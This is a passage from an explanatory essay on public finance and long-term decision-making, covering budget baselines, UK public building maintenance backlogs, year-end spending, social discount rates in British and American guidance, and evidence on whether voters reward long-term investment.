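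The tax law of 2025 shows how much the baseline matters. In 2017 Congress had passed tax cuts for individuals that mostly expired after 2025, which kept the later years out of the official cost. In 2025 it made most of them permanent. The Congressional Budget Office compared the new law with existing law, under which the cuts would have ended, and estimated that it would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans used a different baseline, called current policy, which assumed that the cuts would continue anyway, so extending them counted as costing nothing. The cost of the cuts after 2025 was therefore never counted against the Senate's limits, first because the cuts were due to end and then because they were assumed to continue. The same law created new deductions for tips and overtime pay that expire after 2028.

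Even a well-measured cost may not change how legislators vote. The Brookings Institution summarised later work by Auerbach and Danny Yagan, which found that from 1984 to 2003 Congress reduced deficits when forecasters projected larger ones. From 2004 to 2023, on average, it did not respond to the projections.

### Britain's maintenance backlog

Repairs to public buildings are a more direct test of the roof calculation. A maintenance backlog is the value of overdue work on an organisation's property. The National Audit Office's *Maintaining public service facilities* (2025) put the UK government's backlog at at least £49 billion in October 2024, or about £710 per person. Military property accounted for £15.3 billion, and schools and health service sites for £13.8 billion each.

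Those figures are rough. The defence estimate includes work due over the next ten years, and the schools estimate rests on surveys from 2017 to 2019. The trend is clearer for hospitals and other National Health Service (NHS) sites in England, where the backlog rose from £5.6 billion in 2014–15 to £13.8 billion in 2023–24, after adjusting for inflation.

Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, called large backlogs in essential public buildings "a false economy". The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, estimated that putting off work in the backlog can multiply its cost by more than 1.5 within two to four years. That is equivalent to growth of at least 11% a year over four years, or 22% a year over two. The 3.5% discount rate in the roof example is far too low to justify such a delay.

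The public has already felt some of the effects. The Victoria Law Courts in Birmingham lost 4,176 courtroom days between May 2022 and January 2024 because of a broken fire alarm system. Since 2010 the prison service has closed more than 4,100 cells because they were dilapidated, which is more than the combined capacity of its two newest prisons.

A government cannot give its buildings a sensible terminal value if it does not know what condition they are in. For 2022–23, the Cabinet Office received data on the condition of only 64% of the buildings it asked about, and it feared that the rest were in the worst condition. Only the NHS in England published its maintenance backlog every year. The Committee of Public Accounts' *Condition of Government property* (2025) recommended that every department state its backlog in its annual accounts. This would come close to making departments report the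 condition of their buildings at the end of each year.

The auditors and the MPs blamed short-term funding for some of the waste. Departments have yearly maintenance budgets and need the Treasury's permission to carry unspent money into the next year. They therefore divide large projects into yearly pieces and avoid the longer contracts that often give the best value. Contracts take months to arrange, so much of the work happens from January to March, when days are short and the weather is bad. The head of the organisation that looks after military property agreed with the Committee of Public Accounts that it is very challenging to manage a building meant to last sixty years on yearly settlements.

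The Cabinet Office told the MPs that nothing stopped departments from planning further ahead than their budgets. The tax authority, for example, approves and designs major building works in one year and carries them out in the next, with extra jobs ready in case others fall behind. The courts service has published ambitions for the next five and ten years. But neither body is guaranteed the money, and the auditors found that departments rarely plan property investment beyond the current spending review, the Treasury's settlement for the next few years.

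### Short budgets and tight budgets

A yearly budget can harm buildings because it covers too short a period, because it is too small, or both. If the regional government has 4 units of money for the roof over four years but must spend exactly 1 each year, the period is too short. The government might have to turn down a contractor's offer to do all the work in the first summer for 3. If it has only 2 units for the four years, the budget is too small, and the government could not pay for all the work even if it could choose when to spend the money.

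A shortage of money explains much of the British backlog. Government officials told the auditors that it had grown because of past underinvestment, rising costs, many buildings reaching the end of their lives at the same time, and museums' lost income during the pandemic. They did not list yearly budgeting as a cause. In 2020 the education department recommended spending £5.3 billion a year on school buildings once it had expanded its rebuilding programme. It asked for an average of £4 billion a year during the expansion, and the Treasury gave it £3.1 billion. The prison service estimated that it needed £2.8 billion over five years to bring its prisons into fair condition. The government awarded £220 million for prison and probation maintenance in 2024–25 and up to £300 million for the year after.

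Even these shortages may partly reflect short-term thinking. Between 2014–15 and 2018–19 the health department moved £4.3 billion from its investment budget to its budget for daily costs, partly to support hospitals in financial trouble. Some of that money could never have gone to maintenance, because the department had already reserved it for other purposes, and some was for software. But the auditors also noted that ministers and officials change jobs often, so someone else is likely to get the credit for a well-kept building. This may be one reason maintenance budgets are tight.

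University laboratories help to separate the two causes. English universities spend about £1.82 billion a year on research infrastructure, and in 2025–26 the public funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) gave them £233 million towards it. They find most of the money themselves and do not have to return their own unspent income to the Treasury every spring. If expiring budgets were the main reason for neglect, their buildings should be in better condition.

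The National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026), a report on spending overseen by the UK science department, found that universities were making short-term repairs after things broke, although preventing faults is usually cheaper. Research England, the part of UKRI that funds English universities, estimated that making their research facilities fully operational would cost about £5.6 billion. Times Higher Education's *Universities ‘need £5.2bn’ to fix crumbling research estates* gives an estimate of £5.2 billion to £5.3 billion, which Research England scaled up from figures from 64 institutions.

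The universities were short of money. Between 2017–18 and 2022–23, their total spending on non-residential building and maintenance fell by 28% after inflation, and by late 2025 the sector's regulator expected 45% of institutions to run a deficit in the 2025–26 academic year. Nancarrow, the director who led the 2026 audit, also linked the reactive repairs to the sector's financial trouble. A shortage of money can therefore lead to neglect even without a year-end deadline.

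Lack of money explains only part of what the auditors found. Universities were also building new laboratories without getting rid of obsolete ones, which added to their future maintenance costs. A new building opens within a few years, but most of its maintenance costs come later. An institution that sets the terminal value of its existing buildings too low will tend to build too much and repair too little, however much money it has.

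### Money that expires at the end of the year

American agencies offer a cleaner test of short budgets, because many have money left near the end of the year. Most must commit their discretionary funds by 30 September or return them to the Treasury. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, modelled an agency that divides its budget between two halves of a year. The agency does not know how useful spending will be in the second half, when an influenza outbreak, for example, might create urgent needs. Each extra dollar spent within a half-year also does less good than the one before. The agency therefore holds money back in the first half, on average. If no emergency comes, it spends the reserve before the deadline, even on things worth less than they cost the public, because leftover money is worth nothing to the agency.

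The economists checked this against 14.6 million federal purchases from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the financial year accounted for 8.7% of the spending, nearly five times the average for the other weeks. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told them that colleagues in the east rang every 30 September at 9 p.m. his time, when their own financial year had ended, to ask whether he could use the three hours left in his. In line with his story, spending on contracts below $100,000 was 75% higher in the Pacific time zone on the last day of the year.

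A late rush could be harmless if agencies had planned good projects in advance. To test this, Liebman and Mahoney looked at ratings of 686 major information technology projects. The ratings were based on cost, punctuality and the judgement of each agency's chief information officer. Projects that began in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating.

The Department of Justice had special permission to carry unspent technology money into the next year, which made it a useful comparison. Only 3.4% of its technology spending fell in the last week of the year, against 9.3% of its other spending. Liebman and Mahoney compared this gap with the same gap at other agencies and estimated that carrying money over reduced the last week's share of technology spending by 9.5 percentage points. The department's late projects were no worse than its earlier ones, but the economists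 caution that this result depends on a small number of contracts.

This is strong evidence that an expiry date changes when agencies spend, and fairly good evidence that it lowers the quality of what they buy. Since the agencies had money left over, a tight budget cannot explain this. The evidence that short budgets lead agencies to neglect lasting things is weaker. The year-end surge was larger than average for building maintenance and repair, so some roofs may get repaired in September only because the money is about to expire.

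### Longer budgets and ring-fenced money

Letting agencies keep their savings works only if they trust the people who set their budgets. If Congress cuts next year's budget by a dollar for every dollar an agency saves, the agency gains nothing by saving. Carrying money over would also weaken Congress's control and might let officials put off decisions, according to an account of the research by Chicago Booth, the business school where Mahoney worked. A short grace period would avoid some of these problems. In Liebman and Mahoney's calibrated model, it produced almost three-quarters of the benefit of unlimited carry-over.

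In Britain, the MPs recommended that the Treasury let departments carry over investment money they could not plan to spend in time. The government was also preparing five-year investment budgets and a ten-year infrastructure strategy. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railways, already has five-year settlements and a plan that reaches 2050. Such budgets make longer contracts possible but add no money, so a prison service with half of what it needs could spend its funds more sensibly but would still not have enough.

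Ring-fencing, which reserves money for a single purpose, deals with a different problem by stopping managers from taking money from the repair budget when daily costs rise. Since 2023–24 the Treasury has required departments to show that any investment money they want to move into daily spending is not taken from necessary maintenance. For universities, UKRI plans to reserve part of its funding from 2027–28 for looking after existing facilities.

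The reserved sum can still be too small. Times Higher Education's *Universities must ‘mend, not build’ as lab budgets fall* (2026) reported that Research England had told universities to stop using its infrastructure funding for new laboratories, just as capital budgets for research outside computing were due to fall by a quarter within two years. Ring-fencing can also delay repairs. The culture department underspent the investment budget of the museums and galleries it sponsors by 9% to 55% every year from 2014–15 to 2023–24, partly because some projects ran late and managers could not move those projects' ring-fenced money to the maintenance backlog.

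A long commitment may also turn out to be a mistake. The 2026 audit found that UKRI had fixed some project budgets before anyone understood the costs well. UKRI spent £46 million of a £49 million budget on upgrading a research aircraft and then decided to take the aircraft out of service.

The National Quantum Computing Centre, which the government set up in 2020 to develop prototype quantum computers, combined a long commitment with room for revision. Its original business case set out a clear programme for the first five years but only indicative aims and costs for the next phase, because nobody knew when a fully capable machine would be possible. In July 2025 the Treasury approved at least £287 million for that phase over ten years. As of March 2026, only one other programme in the science department had a budget that ran beyond the current spending review.

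## How discounting shrinks effects that are decades away

Planners can count a distant effect and still give it almost no weight. Most governments discount future costs and benefits, which means they reduce each one by a set percentage, called the discount rate, for every year until it occurs. The choice of rate matters only for effects within the planning window.

To find what a future benefit is worth today, officials first take out inflation. They then divide the benefit by 1 plus the discount rate r, once for each of the t years they have to wait:

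present value = benefit in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 3.5%, £100 received next year is worth £96.62 today, and £100 received in twenty years is worth about £50. Over a century, a small difference in the discount rate makes a very large difference to the present value.

| Constant discount rate | Who has used it | Value today of £1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | The Stern Review of climate economics (2006) | £249,000 |
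| 3.5% | The British government, for the first 30 years of a project, until October 2026 | £32,000 |
| 7% | The US government, as the higher of its two rates | £1,150 |

An official who used a 7% discount rate would refuse to spend £2,000 today to prevent £1 million of damage in 100 years. Discounting also shrinks the value of the regional government's nursery classes. Without discounting, the classes added 400 units of value and the fuel grant added 200. At 3%, the grant adds 191 units and the classes add only 46, because the benefits of the classes begin after forty years.

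### The Ramsey formula

Many governments base the rate on a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save:

r = δ + μg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which a benefit is discounted each year only because it comes later. Another term, g, is the growth rate of consumption per person. The remaining term, μ, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich.

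Until October 2026, British officials followed HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which set δ at 0.5%, μ at 1 and g at 2%. These values give a discount rate of 2.5%. The Treasury added 1 percentage point for catastrophes and other risks that appraisals usually leave out, which raised the rate to 3.5%.

Pure time preference, or impatience, accounts for a fairly small part of the shrinkage. On its own, the 0.5% rate for impatience would reduce the present value of £1 million in 100 years to £607,000, while the 2% rate for growth would reduce it to £138,000. A government that stopped discounting for impatience would still discount the distant future heavily.

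### Growth and the risk that effects will not last

Few economists object to discounting for growth. If consumption per person rises by 2% a year, people in a hundred years will be about seven times as rich as people today, and an extra pound will do them less good. If they turn out to be poorer, the argument reverses and a later pound counts for more. Discounting for growth therefore depends on a growth forecast. The Treasury used 2%, the average growth rate from 1949 to 1999. Freeman and Groom (2026) considered that figure out of date and recommended 1.5% in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a report the Treasury commissioned.

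Expected benefits may also never occur. A flood bank with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has about a 37% chance of still standing after a century. Multiplying its benefits by that chance has nearly the same effect as discounting them at 1%, but it doesn't imply that later people matter less. Voters are likewise responding to a risk when they give little weight to a promise because they doubt politicians will keep it.

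The philosopher Christian Tarsney applied this reasoning to the far future in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Suppose an action improves the world, but each year there is some chance of an event after which the action no longer makes a difference, such as a disaster that destroys the improvement or someone else bringing about the same improvement anyway. If the action adds v units of value a year until then, and the yearly chance of such an event is q, the expected total can never exceed about v/q, however long the world lasts. A 1% yearly chance limits the expected total to about a hundred years' worth of benefit.

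Even such a small chance is enough to change the regional government's decision. If migration, a new school policy or a rival nursery has a 1% chance each year of making the classes irrelevant to the language's survival, the expected value of the classes falls from 400 units to about 183. The grant, at 197, is then slightly better, even if the government has no pure time preference.

Tarsney found that the case for trying to influence the far future holds up well for someone who simply maximises expected value. On some plausible assumptions, however, the case depends on tiny probabilities of astronomically large benefits, which many people are reluctant to act on.

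A single discount rate accounts poorly for the risk that a project will fail or become obsolete, because an ancient wood and a computer system fail at different rates. Freeman and Groom recommended that officials instead include the risk of obsolescence in each project's estimated benefits.

### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey himself opposed the δ in the formula that bears his name, calling the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on a weak imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared distance in time with distance in space. Someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger cannot excuse himself by saying the stranger was far away. Parfit thought it was no better an excuse that a victim will live much later. At a pure time preference of 5%, one death next year would outweigh a billion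 deaths in 500 years.

One defence of discounting appeals to democracy. The economist Stephen Marglin argued in 1963 that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens, so its appraisals should give less weight to later generations if those citizens care less about them. Parfit replied that this confuses whether a government may overrule its citizens with how much citizens should care about later people. The first is a question about democracy, but citizens cannot answer the second by consulting their own preferences.

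Those preferences are also hard to determine. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an analysis of many experiments that put adults' average discount rate at about 33% a year, though with great uncertainty. Economists modelling whole economies typically use about 5%. Both figures include more than pure time preference. At 33%, a benefit ten years away would lose 94% of its value, so hardly any school would be worth building.

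Another defence of discounting appeals to special ties. Parents may put their own children ahead of strangers, and perhaps a generation may favour its children and grandchildren over more distant descendants. Parfit accepted some of this, but pointed out that it would not justify a constant rate. People have a closer tie to their grandchildren than to their descendants in 300 years, but hardly a closer tie to those descendants than to descendants in 600 years, so the discount should level off. Special ties also do not excuse serious harm. A government may spend more on its own citizens' welfare than on foreigners', but it may not discount foreigners' deaths when it decides whether to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen answered some of Parfit's objections in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive δ?* (2022) and found the argument from special ties most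 promising for decisions humanity makes as a whole, such as those on climate change.

The regional government's special ties to today's pupils could therefore give it a reason to help them before the pupils of 2150, but not a reason to bury waste that will poison those later pupils.

The British Treasury kept pure time preference (δ) at 0.5%, but for projects with effects beyond 50 years it also required a second calculation that left δ out. It cited the Stern Review, which had rejected pure time preference for large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. At the Treasury's long-term rates, £1 million in 100 years was worth about £51,000 in the first calculation and £77,000 in the second. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, urged the 2026 review to set δ at zero. Freeman and Groom kept it at 0.5%, but admitted that good evidence on it is scarce.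 They would drop the second calculation and have officials publish the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that people could discuss fairness separately.

### When it pays to use something up

Discounting can lead even an owner with an unlimited planning horizon to destroy a resource that could have lasted indefinitely. The mathematician Colin Clark showed this in 1973 for animals such as whales. Economists had usually blamed overhunting on open access, since no hunter gains by sparing a whale that another will catch. Clark instead considered a single owner who controlled the whole population and wanted to maximize profit.

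In a simplified version, the owner can sell the entire stock today for 100 units or keep it and earn 2 units a year forever. The present value of a constant yearly income that starts next year and never ends is the income divided by the discount rate:

- at 5%, keeping the stock is worth 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40, so the owner sells
- at 1%, keeping it is worth 2 ÷ 0.01 = 200, so the owner keeps it

The two options are worth the same at a discount rate of 2%, which is also the yearly return on the stock. In Clark's full model, driving the animals to extinction is profitable when the discount rate is far enough above the rate at which they can reproduce and the last ones are still worth catching. Slow-growing resources are therefore most at risk of being used up, since a wood that gains 2% in value each year earns less than an investment that returns 5%.

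Selling might even benefit later generations. The 100 units, invested at 5%, would pay 5 a year forever, more than twice what the stock produced. But later generations benefit only if the owner invests the money and passes it on, and if money can replace what was lost. A government that spends the proceeds within its term leaves its successors with neither the stock nor the money.

### Rates that fall over time

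Nobody knows the right discount rate for the next century. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that this uncertainty is a reason to use lower rates for more distant effects.

When the right discount rate is uncertain, Weitzman averaged the present values produced by the possible rates, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A benefit of £1 million in 100 years is worth £370,000 today at 1% and £1,150 at 7%. The average is about £185,000, the same as discounting at a single rate of 1.7%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give about £20,000. For a benefit only ten years away, the equivalent single rate is 3.5%. This rate falls towards the lowest possible rate as the delay grows, because the present value at 7% adds almost nothing to the average.

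Tarsney's argument has the same feature. If someone is unsure whether an effect has a 1% or a 0.01% chance of being nullified each year, most of its expected value in the distant future comes from the 0.01% case.

Britain adopted declining discount rates in 2003, and many other governments followed. Freeman and Groom tested the case for them on British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. They found that the possibility of a long period of slower growth supported a declining rate, while ordinary ups and downs in growth gave little reason for one. Many of the people they surveyed expected growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. Freeman and Groom concluded that the rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points by the hundredth year, somewhat less than in the existing guidance. They considered results beyond 125 years so sensitive to the rate that officials should analyse the effects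 on people's welfare directly.

### Goods that grow scarcer

The growth argument depends on later people having more of everything. They may have seven times as many manufactured goods but fewer wetlands, in which case an extra wetland will be worth more to them than it is to us. The economists Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson argued in *An Even Sterner Review* (2008) that the rising price of scarce environmental goods could justify strong climate policy even at a fairly high discount rate. The economist Moritz Drupp estimated in 2018 that ecosystem services, such as clean water and pollination, warrant a discount rate about one percentage point lower than manufactured goods do.

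Governments can either discount the benefits of ecosystems at a lower rate, a method known as dual discounting, or keep one rate and raise the price they put on those benefits each year. The arithmetic is nearly the same. If a wood's benefits become 1.5% more valuable every year and the discount rate is 3%, the effect is the same as discounting them at about 1.5%. A benefit worth £1 million at today's prices that arrives in 100 years is then worth £231,000 now, compared with £52,000 if its price stays the same.

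In its *Environmental Discount Rate Review Conclusion* (2021), the Treasury rejected a separate discount rate for environmental effects as too imprecise and chose to adjust their prices. Freeman and Groom agreed, and recommended that the price of ecosystem services rise with incomes by default. But this method has no effect if officials forget to raise the prices. For things that consumer goods cannot replace, Freeman and Groom proposed calculating the price from a fixed conservation target, as the Treasury already does for carbon.

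Under the February 2026 guidance, British officials discounted health at 1.5%. They left out the 2% for growth because an extra year of life does not lose its value as people get richer. York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* (2026) adds that people cannot save or trade health as they can money. Freeman and Groom would convert health into money, raise its value by about 2% a year and then use the ordinary rate, which gives nearly the same result.

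### Official rates in Britain and the United States

British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013, updated 2026) when they propose significant spending. The Treasury changed its approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. University of York (2026) reports that the headline discount rate fell from 3.5% to 3%. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

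Freeman and Groom reached 3% in two steps. First, their version of the Ramsey formula gave 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5%, or 2.375%. They subtracted 0.5 percentage points because the chance of a severe economic disaster makes saving more valuable, compared the resulting 1.875% with other evidence, including yields on inflation-linked government bonds, and settled on 2%. They then added one percentage point for risk, because most public projects bring their largest benefits when the country is prosperous and people need those benefits less.

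American discount rates have changed with the presidency. The White House budget office sets them in a document called Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies were to use both 3% and 7%; the 7% rate was an estimate of the return on private capital. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with 2%. According to the National Law Review, the rate was to fall gradually to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172. *Circular A-4* (2025), a journal article on the revision, explains that agencies would stop using 7% and instead adjust directly for a policy's effects on investment.

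The new circular began applying to proposed regulations in March 2024 and lasted less than a year. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* quotes President Trump's executive order to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, and *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* dates the reversal to February 2025.

| Guidance | First 30 years | Later years | Value today of 1 million in 100 years |
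|---|---|---|---|
| UK, until October 2026 | 3.5% | 3%, then 2.5% from year 76 | 51,000 |
| UK, as Freeman and Groom recommended | 3% | 2.5%, then 2.25% from year 76 | 78,000 |
| US, 2003 circular, restored in 2025 | 3% and 7% | No set decline | 52,000 and 1,150 |
| US, 2023 circular, revoked in 2025 | 2% | Falling to 1.1% | More than 138,000 |

The reversal cut the official weight of an effect a century away by more than 60% at the lower American discount rate and by more than 99% at the higher one, although the effect itself had not changed.

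### Present bias

With a constant discount rate, a one-year delay always reduces an effect's present value by the same percentage, whether the delay comes next year or in fifty years. A person with present bias gives extra weight to whatever happens now. Growiec and Prettner note that many studies have found present bias, though they leave it out of their own model.

Present bias makes successive plans contradict each other. Suppose the regional government halves the weight of everything after the current year. It considers training language teachers next year, at a cost of 6 units, for a benefit of 8 units the year after. Both are in the future, so they count as 3 and 4, and the government puts the training in its plan. A year later, the cost is immediate and counts as 6, while the benefit still counts as 4. The government postpones the training by a year, and it could do the same every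 year after that, even if it always sincerely intends to train the teachers the following year.

A group can be inconsistent over time even if none of its members is. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv showed in 2015 that when people have different constant discount rates, any efficient way of combining their preferences will be inconsistent over time unless it follows only one person's preferences.

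Official schedules with declining rates can also cause reversals. Under Freeman and Groom's schedule, a project that costs £100 in year 30 and returns £102.80 in year 31 passes today because the rate between those years is 2.5%. In thirty years, officials restarting the schedule from its first year would use 3% and reject the project. The American rates of 2023 avoided some of these reversals by applying to calendar years. A reversal may be sensible if officials have since learned that growth will be faster than they thought.

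Short planning cycles make present bias more harmful because each new plan is another chance to put off the cost. But frequent reviews have benefits, as in Dutch water planning.

### Extinction risk as a reason for impatience

Growiec and Prettner model the risk of human extinction, which no later plan could correct. In their model, a person faces a yearly chance m of dying and a yearly chance M that humanity goes extinct. If she cares only about herself, she multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − m)(1 − M), because she must survive both risks to enjoy it. She treats the two risks the same way, so her discount rate is roughly m + M.

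If a person cares about her descendants as much as herself, births can make up for deaths. In a family of constant size, somebody replaces each person who dies, so the discount rate doesn't depend on individual mortality. It equals M, the annual risk of extinction, which births can't offset. Raising M from 0.1% to 1% would reduce the weight the family gives to consumption in 100 years, relative to consumption today, from about 90% to 37%.

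In the model, people's decisions depend on the risk they perceive. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to see extinction as more likely, whether from climate change, pandemics or AI, will become more impatient and less willing to pay for long-term projects, including projects to prevent extinction. They allow an exception when people believe a particular measure will work, because people can then approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

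That exception may cover much of what matters, since people usually pay for prevention because they expect it to work. The model gives discount rates but includes no decision about prevention. In a simple extension, each year of survival is worth v, so at an annual risk of M the expected value of the future is about v/M. Removing the whole risk for a single year is worth M × v/M, or v, whether M is 1% or 10%. The philosopher David Thorstad has reached the same result. In this case, a higher risk neither weakens nor strengthens the incentive. The paradox is more convincing for research that will take decades to reduce the risk, because humanity may not survive to use it.

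Freeman and Groom recommended a lower discount rate for projects that prepare for disasters most people would survive, such as pandemics, because these projects bring their largest benefits when society needs them most. They proposed a rate of 1.5%, falling to 0.75% from year 76. Under this schedule, £1 million in 100 years is worth about £339,000 today.

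## Elections and what voters reward

Officials may discount a project's benefits carefully, but elected politicians decide whether to fund it. Suppose an appraisal favours a new flood bank, and the regional government has three years until the next election. Taxes would rise immediately and lorries would block the river road, but the bank would not be finished until a few months after the vote. By election day, voters would have paid most of the extra tax and put up with most of the disruption without yet getting any flood protection.

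The government might also lose power before a project opens, and its opponents would then get the credit. Credit for something slower, such as the nursery classes, is even less certain, because a party with a 60% chance of winning each election has only a 22% chance of winning the next three in a row. Jacques, in *Electoral competition and the party politics of public investments*, adds that a later government can divert the money, so the people who pay for an investment have reason to doubt that they will ever get it.

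This account assumes that voters punish early costs without giving credit for later benefits, and that politicians expect them to.

### The political business cycle

The economist William Nordhaus gave the account its best-known mathematical form in "The Political Business Cycle" (1975). In his model, a government can reduce unemployment quickly by stimulating the economy, while inflation builds up gradually as people come to expect it. Voters judge the government on past unemployment and inflation, and they remember recent years best. To win votes, the government accepts higher unemployment early in its term, then stimulates the economy before the election, which leaves much of the inflation for afterwards. Nordhaus concluded that a democracy like this would also have too much inflation in the long run, because voters don't take future inflation into account.

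A simplified version of the voters' judgement can be applied to the flood bank:

vote score = sum over each year t of the term of [m^(T − t) × x_t]

Here x_t is how good or bad year t is for voters, T is the election year, and m is the fraction of a year's weight that remains after each further year. If the term lasts four years and m is 1/2, the years count for 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. A flood bank that costs voters 8 units in the first year lowers the score by 1, while the same cost in the election year lowers it by 8. Forgetful voters therefore make it easier for a new government to impose an early cost, but they give it no reason to do so, because benefits from year five onwards add nothing to the score.

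Later tests only partly support the model. *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia* (Bonfiglioli and Gancia, 2013) reviews many of them. In a sample of 74 countries, governments were more likely to win re-election after high growth, as Nordhaus would expect. But loose budgets reduced their chances, and studies within the United States, Israel and Colombia found that voters sometimes punish overspending. Governments seem to loosen their budgets before elections mainly where voters cannot easily monitor them.

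Bonfiglioli and Gancia offer an explanation of how short-sighted policies such as overspending can persist even if voters are fully rational and do not reward them. Voters want to keep able politicians, but they see only this year's results, not how much the government has set aside for the future. Suppose everyone expects a government to move 3 units from maintenance to visible services. Voters then subtract 3 from the results they see. A government that moves the money gains nothing, but one that spends it on maintenance looks 3 units less able than it is.

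The model also predicts that this pressure weakens in turbulent times, when it is harder to judge a politician's ability from results. Bonfiglioli and Gancia found that deficits in 20 rich countries between 1975 and 2000 tended to shrink after periods of economic volatility. That fits the prediction, although lenders may also have pressed governments in unstable economies to borrow less.

### Disaster relief and disaster preparedness

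The best-known evidence on voters comes from American disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined data on election results, disaster damage, and federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness for most of the 3,141 US counties. They covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and counted spending in the three years before each election. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness spending included flood control and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for the overall result of each election, so that lasting differences between counties and national swings would not be mistaken for effects of spending.

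The president's party gained votes in counties where the government had spent more on disaster relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points. Nationally, a 1% rise in relief spending, about $122 million over an election cycle, would win an estimated 4,500 votes, or one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

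Healy and Malhotra then estimated how much money preparedness saved. Counties that had received 1% more preparedness money over the previous two election cycles suffered about 0.105% less damage in the current one. Total damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so that reduction was worth about $49.4 million. The extra 1% of spending cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7. Including later cycles raised the estimate to about $15, assuming 4% annual interest and protection that wears out by 6% a year. These are average returns, and the next project would probably save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones.

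The paper's own tests are evidence against simple impatience, despite its title. If voters remembered only recent events, spending in the final year should have mattered most, but it had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters also gave no credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so uncertainty about which president deserved credit does not explain the result well.

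Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but showed no response to collective relief, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. Much of the difference in how voters responded to relief and preparedness may therefore reflect a preference for cheques over public works, regardless of when the benefits arrive. Healy and Malhotra still call voters myopic, in the sense that they will not pay for protection before a disaster happens.

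Voters have sometimes supported prevention. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Support reached 67% in Los Angeles County, which would get little direct benefit from most of the spending. But such concern may not last. Late in 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question allowed only one answer, so comparing the two figures overstates the fall.

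Gasper and Reeves (2011) later studied elections for governor as well as president from 1970 to 2006. They found that voters punished governors and presidents for severe weather damage, which politicians cannot control, but responded far more strongly to what officials did about it. This suggests that voters pay attention to government action after a disaster, though it does not show whether they would notice that a flood had been prevented.

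### Impatience or distrust

A voter may oppose a flood bank because she cares little about floods in twenty years, or because she cares a great deal but expects the government to spend the money on something else. In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2008) designed an experiment to tell these motives apart.

In one experiment, 1,067 American adults read a short brief on Social Security, the public pension system. It proposed a small tax rise and benefit cut now to avoid much larger ones later. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the trouble would come in 5, 10 or 40 years. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the proposal was about 0.10 lower among those told 40 years than among those told 5. That is a moderate effect, about as large as the difference associated with having a college degree.

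The delay mattered most to people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money. Their willingness to pay fell by 18 points on a 100-point scale when the benefits were 40 years away instead of 5. The delay made no detectable difference to people with more trust in how the government used money. Impatient people should prefer earlier benefits even from a government they trust, so Jacobs and Matthews concluded that doubt about the government explained most of the discounting.

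The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that delay matters. Jacobs and Matthews assigned the delays at random but could only measure trust, and trusting people may differ from others in many ways. Telling some respondents that experts thought the plan would work barely changed their confidence in it. The link with trust was also clear for only one of three trust questions, and only when respondents had to say whether they would be willing to pay.

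The published article, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), added a second round of interviews and reached the same conclusion. It also ruled out the possibility that trusting people had only skimmed the brief, because they spent about as long reading it as everyone else. It found that people doubted both that the policy would work and that politicians would keep to it, but it found little sign of impatience.

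Further experiments tested whether a policy's rules affect trust in it. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, argued that support for public investment depends on whether institutions make its promised benefits credible. According to Ogami, Americans in these experiments were more willing to accept higher taxes for an investment when the rules made it hard for politicians to divert the money. Jacobs described taxpayers as demanding "ironclad assurances". If that is right, a government could win support for the flood bank by putting the tax in a fund that can't be spent on anything else. Changing who votes, such as by giving parents extra votes, would do less to reduce doubts about whether the money will be spent as promised.

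Finnish evidence is harder to reconcile with this explanation. In *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, a survey experiment, people accepted policies that would pay off in 5 to 10 years, but support dropped sharply when the benefits were 20 to 30 years away. Trust in parliament, politicians and parties made no difference. Impatience is also hard to measure directly. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* points out that standard methods tend to mix attitudes to delay with attitudes to risk, which researchers in this debate are trying to separate.

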